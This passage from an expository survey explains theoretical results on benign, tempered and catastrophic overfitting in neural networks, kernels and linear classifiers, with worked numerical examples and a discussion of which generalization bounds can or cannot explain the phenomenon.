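The output weights $a_j$ are $\pm 1/\sqrt m$ at random and stay fixed, while gradient descent on the logistic loss trains all the $w_j$. The function $\phi$ is a smoothed *leaky ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers roughly unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope $\gamma > 0$, with a rounded corner in between. For a large enough constant $C$, they assume

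$$p \ge C\max\{n\|\mu\|^2,\ n^2\ln(n/\delta)\}, \qquad \|\mu\|^2 \ge C\ln(n/\delta), \qquad \eta \le 1/C,$$

along with at least $C\ln(1/\delta)$ examples, a small step size and even smaller starting weights. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, enough steps of gradient descent bring the training loss as close to zero as desired. The network then assigns every training point to its labeled class, flipped or not, and its test error is at most

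$$\eta + 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{Cp}\right).$$

For example, suppose there are 100 examples, five of them mislabeled, with $p = 100{,}000$ and $\|\mu\|^2 = 100$. Every input has a squared length of about 100,000. The inner product of two different inputs has a term of size 100 from the cluster centres and a random term of about 316 in either direction. Both terms are small compared with 100,000, so the inputs are almost orthogonal.

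At the start, all outputs are close to zero, so each example has the same influence on the first step. That step adds roughly a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ to the weights (the slopes of $\phi$ rescale each contribution by a factor between $\gamma^2$ and 1 but never reverse it). At a mislabeled training point, the point's own term pushes the output towards the wrong label with a strength of 100,000. The other 99 examples push it towards the true class with a combined strength of only about 9,000, so the output moves towards the wrong label. A new input has no term of its own in the sum, so the 95 correct examples outweigh the five wrong ones. Its output moves towards the true class with a strength of about 9,000, against a random error of about 3,200.

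This also explains the condition on the dimension. An example's contribution to its own prediction is about $p$. It must exceed the combined contribution of the cluster, which is at most about $n\|\mu\|^2$, and the sum of the random inner products, which could reach $n\sqrt p$ if they all had the same sign. Exceeding $n\sqrt p$ requires $p > n^2$, and the logarithm allows for draws with unusually large inner products.

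Later in training, a few mislabeled examples could come to dominate, because the logistic loss gives more weight to examples that the network fits badly. But the network's output also changes faster on an example with a larger weight, and the other examples barely interfere because they are nearly orthogonal to it, so its loss soon returns to a level similar to theirs. Frei and colleagues extended an argument of Chatterji and Long to prove that the weights of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training. The mislabeled minority therefore never has enough influence to control the classifier. The constant is large, exceeding 1,600 for $\gamma = 0.1$, so the proof covers only noise rates far below 1%, and the 5% in the example is for illustration.

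Ignoring constants, the exponent $n\|\mu\|^4/p$ is the square of the ratio between the push towards the true class and the random error. In the example it equals 10, and the bound on the excess error is about 0.0001. With $\|\mu\|^2 = 10$ the exponent is 0.1, and the bound is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. The error itself can also be much larger in the second case. On Gaussian clusters, the linear classifier with weight vector $\sum_i y_i x_i$ would put about 0.3% of new inputs in the wrong cluster in the first case and about 39% in the second.

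The failure at $\|\mu\|^2 = 10$ comes from too little information about $\mu$ in the examples, not from overfitting. Frei and colleagues cite a lower bound on the error of every learning method, by Christophe Giraud and Nicolas Verzelen, for standard normal clusters with clean labels. It has the same exponent up to constants, so no method can predict well in that setting when the exponent is small. The exponent is larger by a factor of $n$ than in the linear result of Chatterji and Long, and without that factor it would be only 0.1 in the first case too. This improvement doesn't require a network, because Tsigler and colleagues later got the same factor for the linear classifier on Gaussian data.

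### Beyond the tangent kernel, but not far from linear

Earlier proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks relied on the neural tangent kernel. The theorem of Frei and colleagues does not need a wide network and holds even for a single neuron. The weights also do not stay close to their starting values. After one step, they have changed by at least $\gamma\|\mu\|/C$ times their starting size, and because the logistic loss never reaches zero, they grow without limit as training continues. Frei and colleagues describe their theorem as the first guarantee of benign overfitting that does not depend on the parameters evolving in an effectively linear way.

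The task is still linear, since the best boundary between two symmetric clusters is flat. The theorem shows that a nonlinear network does no worse than a linear method on this task, but it doesn't show that a network can learn something a linear classifier could not. Frei and colleagues expect the test error to be much harder to analyse when the best boundary is curved.

The dimension condition is the bigger obstacle to applying the theorem. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $n^2$ is 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 numbers. The dimension is too small by a factor of about 800,000, even ignoring the logarithm and the constant. At 3,072 dimensions, the condition would allow at most about 55 images. Frei and colleagues left open what happens when a network has enough parameters to fit the data but the examples outnumber the input dimensions.

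Fitting noisy labels can harm linear classifiers even when the dimension $p$ exceeds the sample size $n$, if it does so by only a constant factor. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied the two-cluster model with Gaussian inputs and $p/n$ fixed above 1. The error of the maximum-margin classifier shrinks as a power of $n$ when labels are clean, but with flipped labels its excess error stays above a positive constant however large $n$ gets. That constant gets smaller as $p/n$ grows, and stopping gradient descent early at a suitable step avoids the problem.

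### Convolutional networks and a sharp threshold

Two related papers give each input two patches, as a crude model of a photograph in which only part matters. One patch is $\tilde y\mu$, and the other is Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions. A small convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches. It can fit the training set either by learning $\mu$ or by memorizing the noise patches, but only learning $\mu$ helps on new inputs.

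Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, used clean labels and neurons that output $\max(0,z)^q$ with $q > 2$. They write each filter as its starting value, plus a multiple of $\mu$, plus a multiple of each training noise patch, and follow these coefficients through training. Let SNR be the length of $\mu$ divided by the typical length of a noise patch. If $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is large enough, the network learns $\mu$, the coefficients of the noise patches stay about as small as they were at the start, and the test loss is close to zero. If $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is too small, the test loss stays above a constant. This is not benign overfitting in the sense of the regression theorem, because there are no wrong labels to fit, as Frei and colleagues also noted. Cao and colleagues had already written that adding flipped labels would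 not change their main message.

In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) included mislabeled images and used the ordinary ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. The network now has to memorize some noise patches, because nothing else in a mislabeled image supports its label. With noise of variance 1, the outcome depends on the same quantity as before, $n\|\mu\|^4/d$. If $n\|\mu\|^4 \ge C_1 d$, the test error is at most $\eta + \exp(-n\|\mu\|^4/(C_2 d))$. If $n\|\mu\|^4 \le C_3 d$, it is at least $\eta + 0.1$. Only values of $n\|\mu\|^4/d$ between $C_3$ and $C_1$ remain undecided. The proof again shows that all training losses fall at about the same rate and requires a dimension above the order of $n^2$.

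A similar result therefore holds with flipped labels, but the thresholds are very different. With 100 examples and 100 million dimensions per patch, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Cao and colleagues' condition with $q = 3$ requires $\|\mu\|^2$ to be about 4.6 million, while Kou and colleagues' requires 1,000. One likely reason is that with a power above 2, a filter grows faster the more strongly it already responds, so whichever component leads early on outgrows the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because one paper bounds the test loss and the other counts errors.

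Unlike in the two-cluster model, failure below the threshold occurs here because gradient descent on the convolutional network does not extract information that is present in the data. The patch $\pm\mu$ appears in every image without any noise, so a method that looked for repeated patches would find it immediately.

### When the clusters are far apart

The condition $p \ge Cn\|\mu\|^2$ puts a ceiling on the distance between the clusters. Tsigler and colleagues removed it for ridge regression and minimum-norm classifiers, and also let the variance differ between directions, with a short head and a tail of high effective rank. If both clusters are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, a linear classifier $w$ puts a new input in the wrong cluster with probability $\Phi(-\rho)$, where

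$$\rho = \frac{\mu^\top w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The larger $\rho$ is, the better. For the minimum-norm classifier, once $\mu$ is long enough for any guarantee, $\rho$ is with high probability at least a constant times

$$\frac{N}{(1+\sigma_\eta N)\sqrt V + D}.$$

$N$ grows with the square of the length of $\mu$, and $D$ grows in proportion to the length. $V$ does not depend on $\mu$. Up to a constant, it equals $k^*/n + n/R_{k^*}$, the error from noise per unit of noise variance in the regression theorem. The factor $\sigma_\eta$ measures the label noise and is zero when no labels flip. The bound passes through several regimes as $\mu$ gets longer in a fixed direction.

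| Length of $\mu$ | Lower bound on $\rho$, up to constants | Growth with $\|\mu\|$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | none | |
| Moderate | $N/\sqrt V$ | quadratic |
| Longer, for some directions of $\mu$ | $N/D$ | linear |
| Very long, with flipped labels | $1/(\sigma_\eta\sqrt V)$ | none |

With equal variances and $p$ much larger than $n$, $N$ is about $n\|\mu\|^2/p$ and $V$ is about $n/p$. The assumptions of Chatterji and Long and of Frei and colleagues keep $N$ below 1, so their results don't cover the last row. In that row, the guarantee can improve only if $V$ shrinks, which requires a short head and a tail of high effective rank, as in regression. If $p$ is a fixed multiple of $n$, $V$ can't shrink, which is consistent with the constant excess error that Wen and colleagues found.

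The link with regression comes from how the classifier fits a flipped label. When the clusters are far apart, a very short vector along $\mu$ assigns nearly every point to its true class. But that vector gives all members of a cluster about the same output, so it can't produce a −1 for one mislabeled member of the +1 cluster. Only the variation within the cluster distinguishes that member from the rest, so the classifier has to add a second vector that uses this variation to fit the flips. This is the same problem as fitting noise in minimum-norm regression. Moving the clusters further apart doesn't shrink the second vector. A new input at a cluster's centre gets an output of about $\pm1$, while the second vector adds a random error of variance about $V$.

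Tsigler and colleagues split the minimum-norm solution under label noise into two orthogonal vectors, one that fits the flipped labels and one that is a multiple of the solution for clean labels. For short $\mu$ this multiple is close to $1-2\eta$. As $\mu$ grows, a random term dominates, and the multiple becomes negative about half the time. Surprisingly, $\mu^\top w$ hardly changes when this happens, because the other vector has a component along $\mu$ that compensates. They show this algebraically but have no intuitive explanation for it.

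In regression, the model misses nearly all of the signal in the tail. In the two-cluster model, however, the classifier can be arbitrarily accurate even when $\mu$ lies entirely in the tail, because $\mu$ shifts the inputs themselves. With clean labels, once the tail has a high effective rank, a ridge penalty brings no substantial benefit, and the best penalty is sometimes negative. With flipped labels, their bound rules out a substantial benefit unless the clusters are very far apart.

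For flipped labels, the bounds guarantee a minimum value of $\rho$, but no upper bound shows that the classifier can't do better. Tsigler and colleagues proved a matching bound only for clean labels, under extra symmetry and independence assumptions on the tail, and only for one fixed quantile of $\rho$. For very long $\mu$, the regression conditions are therefore sufficient for benign overfitting with flipped labels, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Tsigler and colleagues believe the flipped-label bound is tight when $\eta$ is a constant and probably too pessimistic when $\eta$ is very small.

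## Where overfitting does harm, and how the theory was received (2021 to 2026)

In most results so far that show benign overfitting, the number of input dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. In practice, the number of dimensions usually stays fixed as more data are collected. For most common methods, the harm from fitting noise then persists no matter how much data is added.

### Kernels in a fixed dimension

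*Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) studies the kernel $K(x,x') = c^d e^{-c\|x-x'\|}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The paper assumes a smooth true function, inputs spread over a ball, and labels that are off by +1 or −1 at random. For any fixed odd $d$, the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator stays above a positive constant with probability close to 1, even if $c$ is chosen after looking at the data. The restriction to odd $d$ is for technical convenience.

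The proof treats small and large $c$ separately. Neighbouring training points are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. If $c$ is at most of the order of $n^{1/d}$, the fitted function is too smooth to move away quickly from a wrong label. Each label then causes errors in a region of volume about $1/n$, and these $n$ regions together make up a constant share of the ball. If $c$ is larger, the function drops back towards zero between training points and misses the signal. The spiky local average of Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov avoids both problems.

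### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

A method can miss the optimum and still be useful. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classified methods by the limit of their expected error as data accumulate on a fixed task. Belkin was a coauthor, and the Berkeley-led collaboration helped fund the work.

| Overfitting | Squared error in regression tends to | Error rate with $K$ equally common classes tends to | Example |
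|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest achievable | the lowest achievable | spiky local average |
| Tempered | a higher, finite value | a value between the lowest achievable and $1-1/K$ | nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | infinity | $1-1/K$, the rate of random guessing | polynomial through every point |

For kernel regression without a penalty, the regime depends on the kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which correspond to the covariance eigenvalues of linear regression. Mallinar and colleagues start from an existing formula that gives each direction a score,

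$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \text{with } \kappa \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i L_i = n.$$

The score is close to 1 for directions the model learns fully and close to 0 for those it barely uses. With many examples, the total error approaches $\sigma^2 n/(n-\sum_i L_i^2)$. If $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, then $\sum_i L_i^2$ is about $n(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, so the total error tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$ and the excess error to $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. Spectra that are benign under the 2020 theorem are also benign here. Eigenvalues that fall as fast as $i^{-\ln i}$ lead to catastrophic overfitting.

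For the Laplace kernel, $\alpha = (d+1)/d$, so the excess is $\sigma^2/d$, or $0.1\sigma^2$ in 10 dimensions. The eigenvalues of a fully connected ReLU network's tangent kernel decay at the same rate for inputs on a sphere. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, so its error eventually diverges as the number of examples grows. In high dimension, this can take a very large number of examples. Mallinar and colleagues saw no sign of it with a million examples on a sphere of dimension 1,000.

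The derivation is not rigorous, because it treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables. Simulations with Gaussian features matched $\alpha\sigma^2$ closely, but the constant can be wrong for real kernels. For example, in one dimension the Laplace fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring points. At a fraction $t$ of the way along a line, the noise in the fit has variance $((1-t)^2+t^2)\sigma^2$, which averages $\tfrac23\sigma^2$, while the formula gives $\sigma^2$. In the group's simulations the excess shrank in proportion to $1/d$, but they could not tell whether it approached $\sigma^2/d$ or a fraction of it. The figure for 10 dimensions is therefore approximate.

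### Networks trained until they fit everything

Zhang and colleagues had already shown that a network's test error rises with label noise. Mallinar and colleagues asked whether more data would remove the damage. They trained Wide ResNets, a standard type of image network, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with between 0 and 50% of the training labels flipped. They trained for 60 passes through the data without a weight penalty and measured errors on correctly labeled test images. As the training set grew, the error at each noise level settled at a positive value, a pattern called tempered overfitting.

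In their classification experiments, the plots of test error against label noise seemed to approach straight lines of slope one, so flipping another 10% of the labels lowers accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points. By this measure, networks trained to interpolation are no more robust to label noise than the nearest-neighbour rule, which has the same slope because it copies flipped labels at the rate they occur in the training data.

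When the group stopped training early, at a point chosen by cross-validation, the test error on photographs of the house-number digits 0 and 1 approached zero as the data grew, even with considerable label noise. When the same networks were trained to interpolation, their test error again settled on a roughly straight line. In a small regression experiment, the true value was always 1 and the noise had variance 1. The network came close to the optimal test error early in training, but once its training error fell below the noise variance, the test error rose for the rest of the run.

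These datasets were at most moderate in size. Mallinar and colleagues left open tests on large models and large datasets, and whether interpolating networks overfit benignly on some realistic tasks. Their results are compatible with the theorem of Frei and colleagues, which requires the dimension to exceed the square of the number of examples.

In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) proved that overfitting in the same kind of network can be tempered or benign, depending on the input dimension. In their task, every true label is +1 and a fraction $\eta$ of the training labels are flipped to −1. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on the logistic loss with very small steps. Once such a network classifies every training point as labeled, further training moves it towards a network that satisfies the first-order conditions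 for the widest margin. When the inputs are spread evenly over an interval and $n$ is large, every network that satisfies these conditions has an error on clean labels between $c\eta^5$ and $C\sqrt\eta$, for constants $c$ and $C$.

The fifth power comes from runs of five neighbouring mislabeled points. Somewhere in such a run, the network's output must be negative across the whole gap between two points, so new inputs in that gap get the wrong label. If training reaches a local optimum of the margin problem, the error is proportional to $\eta$. On a sphere whose dimension grows as a suitable power of $n$, the clean error shrinks exponentially with the dimension, provided the network comes within a constant factor of the widest margin. The proof requires bias terms, which are constants added inside each neuron. Without them, overfitting can be catastrophic even on this task. In simulations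 at intermediate dimensions, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign.

The harm from overfitting also depends on how error is measured. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* cites a 2023 result by Joshi and colleagues that, for minimum-norm networks with one-dimensional inputs, overfitting is tempered under absolute error and catastrophic under squared error.

### Smoothness and spikes

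Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, extended the negative result on the Laplace kernel to smooth interpolation more generally. A Sobolev norm measures smoothness by the size of a function's derivatives up to some order $k$, using an exponent $p$ to average them over space. (In the rest of this section, $p$ is the exponent of a norm.) The theorem covers every function that fits the training labels exactly and whose norm is at most $\gamma$ times the smallest possible. If $d/p < k < 1.5\,d/p$ and $n$ is large enough, then with high probability the excess risk of all these functions is at least

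$$C\,\gamma^{-pd/(kp-d)},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $n$. The theorem also requires inputs spread over a bounded region with a density bounded above and below, label noise at every input, labels without extreme outliers, and a best predictor that is itself smooth. The Laplace kernel in three dimensions corresponds to $p = 2$ and $k = 2$, which makes the exponent −6. Doubling the allowed norm therefore lowers the guaranteed error by a factor of 64 but does not remove it.

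An interpolator can avoid this result by being far from smooth at the training points. Mallinar and colleagues mention a simple way to build one, which is to take any kernel and add a constant $\delta$ to the similarity of two inputs when they are identical. The minimum-norm interpolator then jumps to the label at each training point and makes the same predictions as ridge regression with penalty $\delta$ everywhere else. The overfitting is benign in any fixed dimension if the original kernel can represent the true function. This is an extreme case of the split into a simple part $\hat f_0$ and a spiky part $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ is nonzero only at the training points.

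### Other norms, other optimizers

Practitioners train many networks with methods other than plain gradient descent, and these methods can favour solutions that minimize a norm other than the Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$. In several settings, the widely used optimizer Adam favours the solution with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute value among its weights. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, asked whether linear regression still overfits benignly when the interpolator minimizes an $\ell_p$ norm other than $\ell_2$.

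They proved that it can for every $p$ above 1, including $\infty$, and without assuming Gaussian inputs. The input coordinates are independent and sub-Gaussian. A head of $|S|$ coordinates, few compared with $n$, carries the signal, and $|N|$ tail coordinates each have variance $s^2$. Leaving out logarithms, overfitting is benign for $p \ge 2$ if

$$s^2|N|^{2-2/p} \ll n \ll |N|,$$

and for $p$ between 1 and 2 if

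$$s^2|N|^{2-2/p}\,|S|^{2/p-1} \ll n \ll |N|^{2-2/p}.$$

For $p = 2$ both reduce to $s^2|N| \ll n \ll |N|$, which agrees with the 2020 theorem. For $p = \infty$ the lower limit on $n$ becomes $s^2|N|^2$, which is far stricter. For the long, thin tail in the linear regression section, with 1,000 examples, $s^2|N|$ is 100, but $s^2|N|^2$ is 10 million. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest weight, so spreading a fit across all the tail weights doesn't increase the norm above that of a single weight of the same size, and the tail fits the signal along with the noise. With noise of variance 1 and a true weight of 1 on one head coordinate, the approximation behind Barzilai and Shamir's proof suggests that the minimum-$\ell_\infty$-norm interpolator would keep less than 2% of that weight. The minimum-Euclidean-norm interpolator keeps about 10/11. Data on which gradient descent overfits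 benignly could therefore be bad for an optimizer that favors solutions with a small $\ell_\infty$ norm.

The upper limit on $n$ becomes very strict as $p$ approaches 1. At $p = 1.1$, a thousand examples would require far more than $10^{16}$ tail coordinates. At $p = 1$ the guarantee fails. Barzilai and Shamir give an example in which each input coordinate randomly takes one of two opposite values and the excess risk grows at least as fast as $\sigma^2\ln n$, with a probability that does not shrink. Earlier proofs that minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolation can be benign covered only Gaussian inputs. The failure at $p = 1$ does not apply to Adam, which is usually biased toward solutions with a small $\ell_\infty$ norm.

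### Vulnerability to small changes in the input

Benign overfitting means low average error on new inputs, which does not protect a model against an attacker who chooses those inputs. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal and colleagues (2020) proved, under certain assumptions about the data, that fitting random label noise creates adversarial risk. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthened their theorem. The paper's experiments suggest that naturally occurring label errors harm robustness less than uniformly random ones.

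*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) goes further, showing that benign overfitting can make the adversarial risk explode even when the true function is robust. The long, thin tail shows how this can happen. With noise of variance 1, the part of the parameter vector that fits the noise has a squared length of about $n\sigma^2/\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i = 1000/100 = 10$, so its length is about 3.2, compared with 1 for the true parameter vector. A random new input barely overlaps with this part. But an attacker can move an input along it. A typical input has a length of about 10.5, so a move of distance 1 is fairly small, yet it changes the prediction by about 3, while the true value changes by at most 1.

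More data makes this worse, because preserving a signal of fixed size in the head requires the tail's total variance to become small compared with $n$. As that ratio shrinks, the noise-fitting part grows without limit.

### Which generalization bounds must fail

Researchers also disagreed about what benign overfitting implies for classical learning theory. In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, Bartlett and Long (2020) studied upper bounds on excess risk that depend only on the learned predictor, the number of examples and the desired confidence. They required the bounds to hold for every distribution in a broad sub-Gaussian class and not to get much worse when the amount of data doubles. They proved that any such bound is sometimes useless. For some ordinary distributions with Gaussian inputs, the minimum-norm interpolator has excess risk at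 most of order $1/\sqrt n$, yet for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, inputs come from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance has one large eigenvalue and about $n^2$ tiny ones, and overfitting is benign. In the second, all training and test inputs come from a fixed pool of $2n$ inputs, drawn in advance from a similar distribution. With about $1.39n$ training draws, the training set contains about $n$ distinct inputs, and about 35% of the pool appears in it exactly once. At each of those inputs, the interpolator fits a single noisy label exactly, so its excess error there equals the noise variance. Bartlett and Long adjusted the noise in the first situation so that the learned predictors have the same distribution in both. Any bound computed from the predictor and the number of distinct inputs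 then takes the same values in both situations, and must be large enough to hold in the second.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, replied that a different kind of classical bound does work. The group included Srebro, another member of the collaboration. They considered only the parameter vectors $w$ that fit the training data exactly and have length at most $B$. For Gaussian data and $B$ at least $\|\theta^*\|$, the total expected squared error of every one of them is, with high probability, at most

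$$(1+\gamma_n)\,\frac{B^2\sum_i\lambda_i}{n},$$

where $\gamma_n$ shrinks to zero. After removing the head from the sum and bounding the length of the minimum-norm interpolator, they get a total error of at most about

$$\left(\sigma + \|\theta^*\|\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}\right)^2.$$

This bound tends to $\sigma^2$ under essentially the conditions of the 2020 theorem, but it is loose for moderate samples. For the long, thin tail with $\sigma = 1$, it allows an excess of about 0.73 even without the correction factors, while the sharper approximation gives 0.026.

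Koehler and colleagues note that their result is consistent with Bartlett and Long, whose impossibility theorem does not cover bounds that use the training error. This matters because some of the pool's inputs appear in the training set several times with conflicting labels. No function can fit that training set exactly, so the training error shows which situation one is in. The reply is still narrow, because the proof assumes Gaussian inputs.

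### Does older theory already explain it?

In a position paper, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that benign overfitting never required a new theory. A model can be flexible enough to fit anything, provided it prefers simple solutions among those that fit. As an example he uses a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the power of $x$. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. For a formal account, he turns to a bound that is decades old. Choose a probability $P(h)$ for every possible predictor $h$ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor satisfies

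$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{training error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a trained network compresses to a small file, one can choose $P$ so that $\ln(1/P(h))$ is small, however many parameters the network has. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. The bound uses the training error, so Bartlett and Long's theorem does not rule it out.

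This is a good answer to the random-label experiment. A network trained on true labels compresses well and one trained on random labels does not, so the bound distinguishes the two cases, which capacity measures cannot do. Wilson is also right that the phenomenon is not specific to neural networks, as Belkin, Bartlett and their co-authors had shown from 2018 on.

But Wilson uses "benign overfitting" to mean that a model can fit noise and still predicts well on structured data. This is weaker than what the theorems describe, which is a model that has actually fitted the noise and still predicts almost optimally. He also repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly corrupted labels, using a Gaussian process (a probabilistic version of kernel regression), and reports that accuracy "steadily degrades" as more labels are altered. This looks like what Mallinar and colleagues call tempered overfitting.

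The bound cannot establish the stronger claim. Suppose there are two classes and 10% of the labels flip at random. A predictor that fits all $n$ labels contains a record of which ones flipped, and by Shannon's information theory that record takes about 0.47 bits (0.325 nats) per example on average. So $\ln(1/P(h))$ is typically at least about $0.325n$, and the bound on the error rate cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.325/2}$, or about 40%, however much data there is. A sharper version for predictors with no training errors still stops at about 28%, well above the lowest achievable error of 10%.

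Preferring short descriptions does not make overfitting benign in practice either. Kornowski and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Manoj and Srebro that choosing the shortest description that fits the data leads to tempered overfitting. The description's length includes everything needed to record the noise, even when, as in benign linear regression, that record hardly affects predictions.
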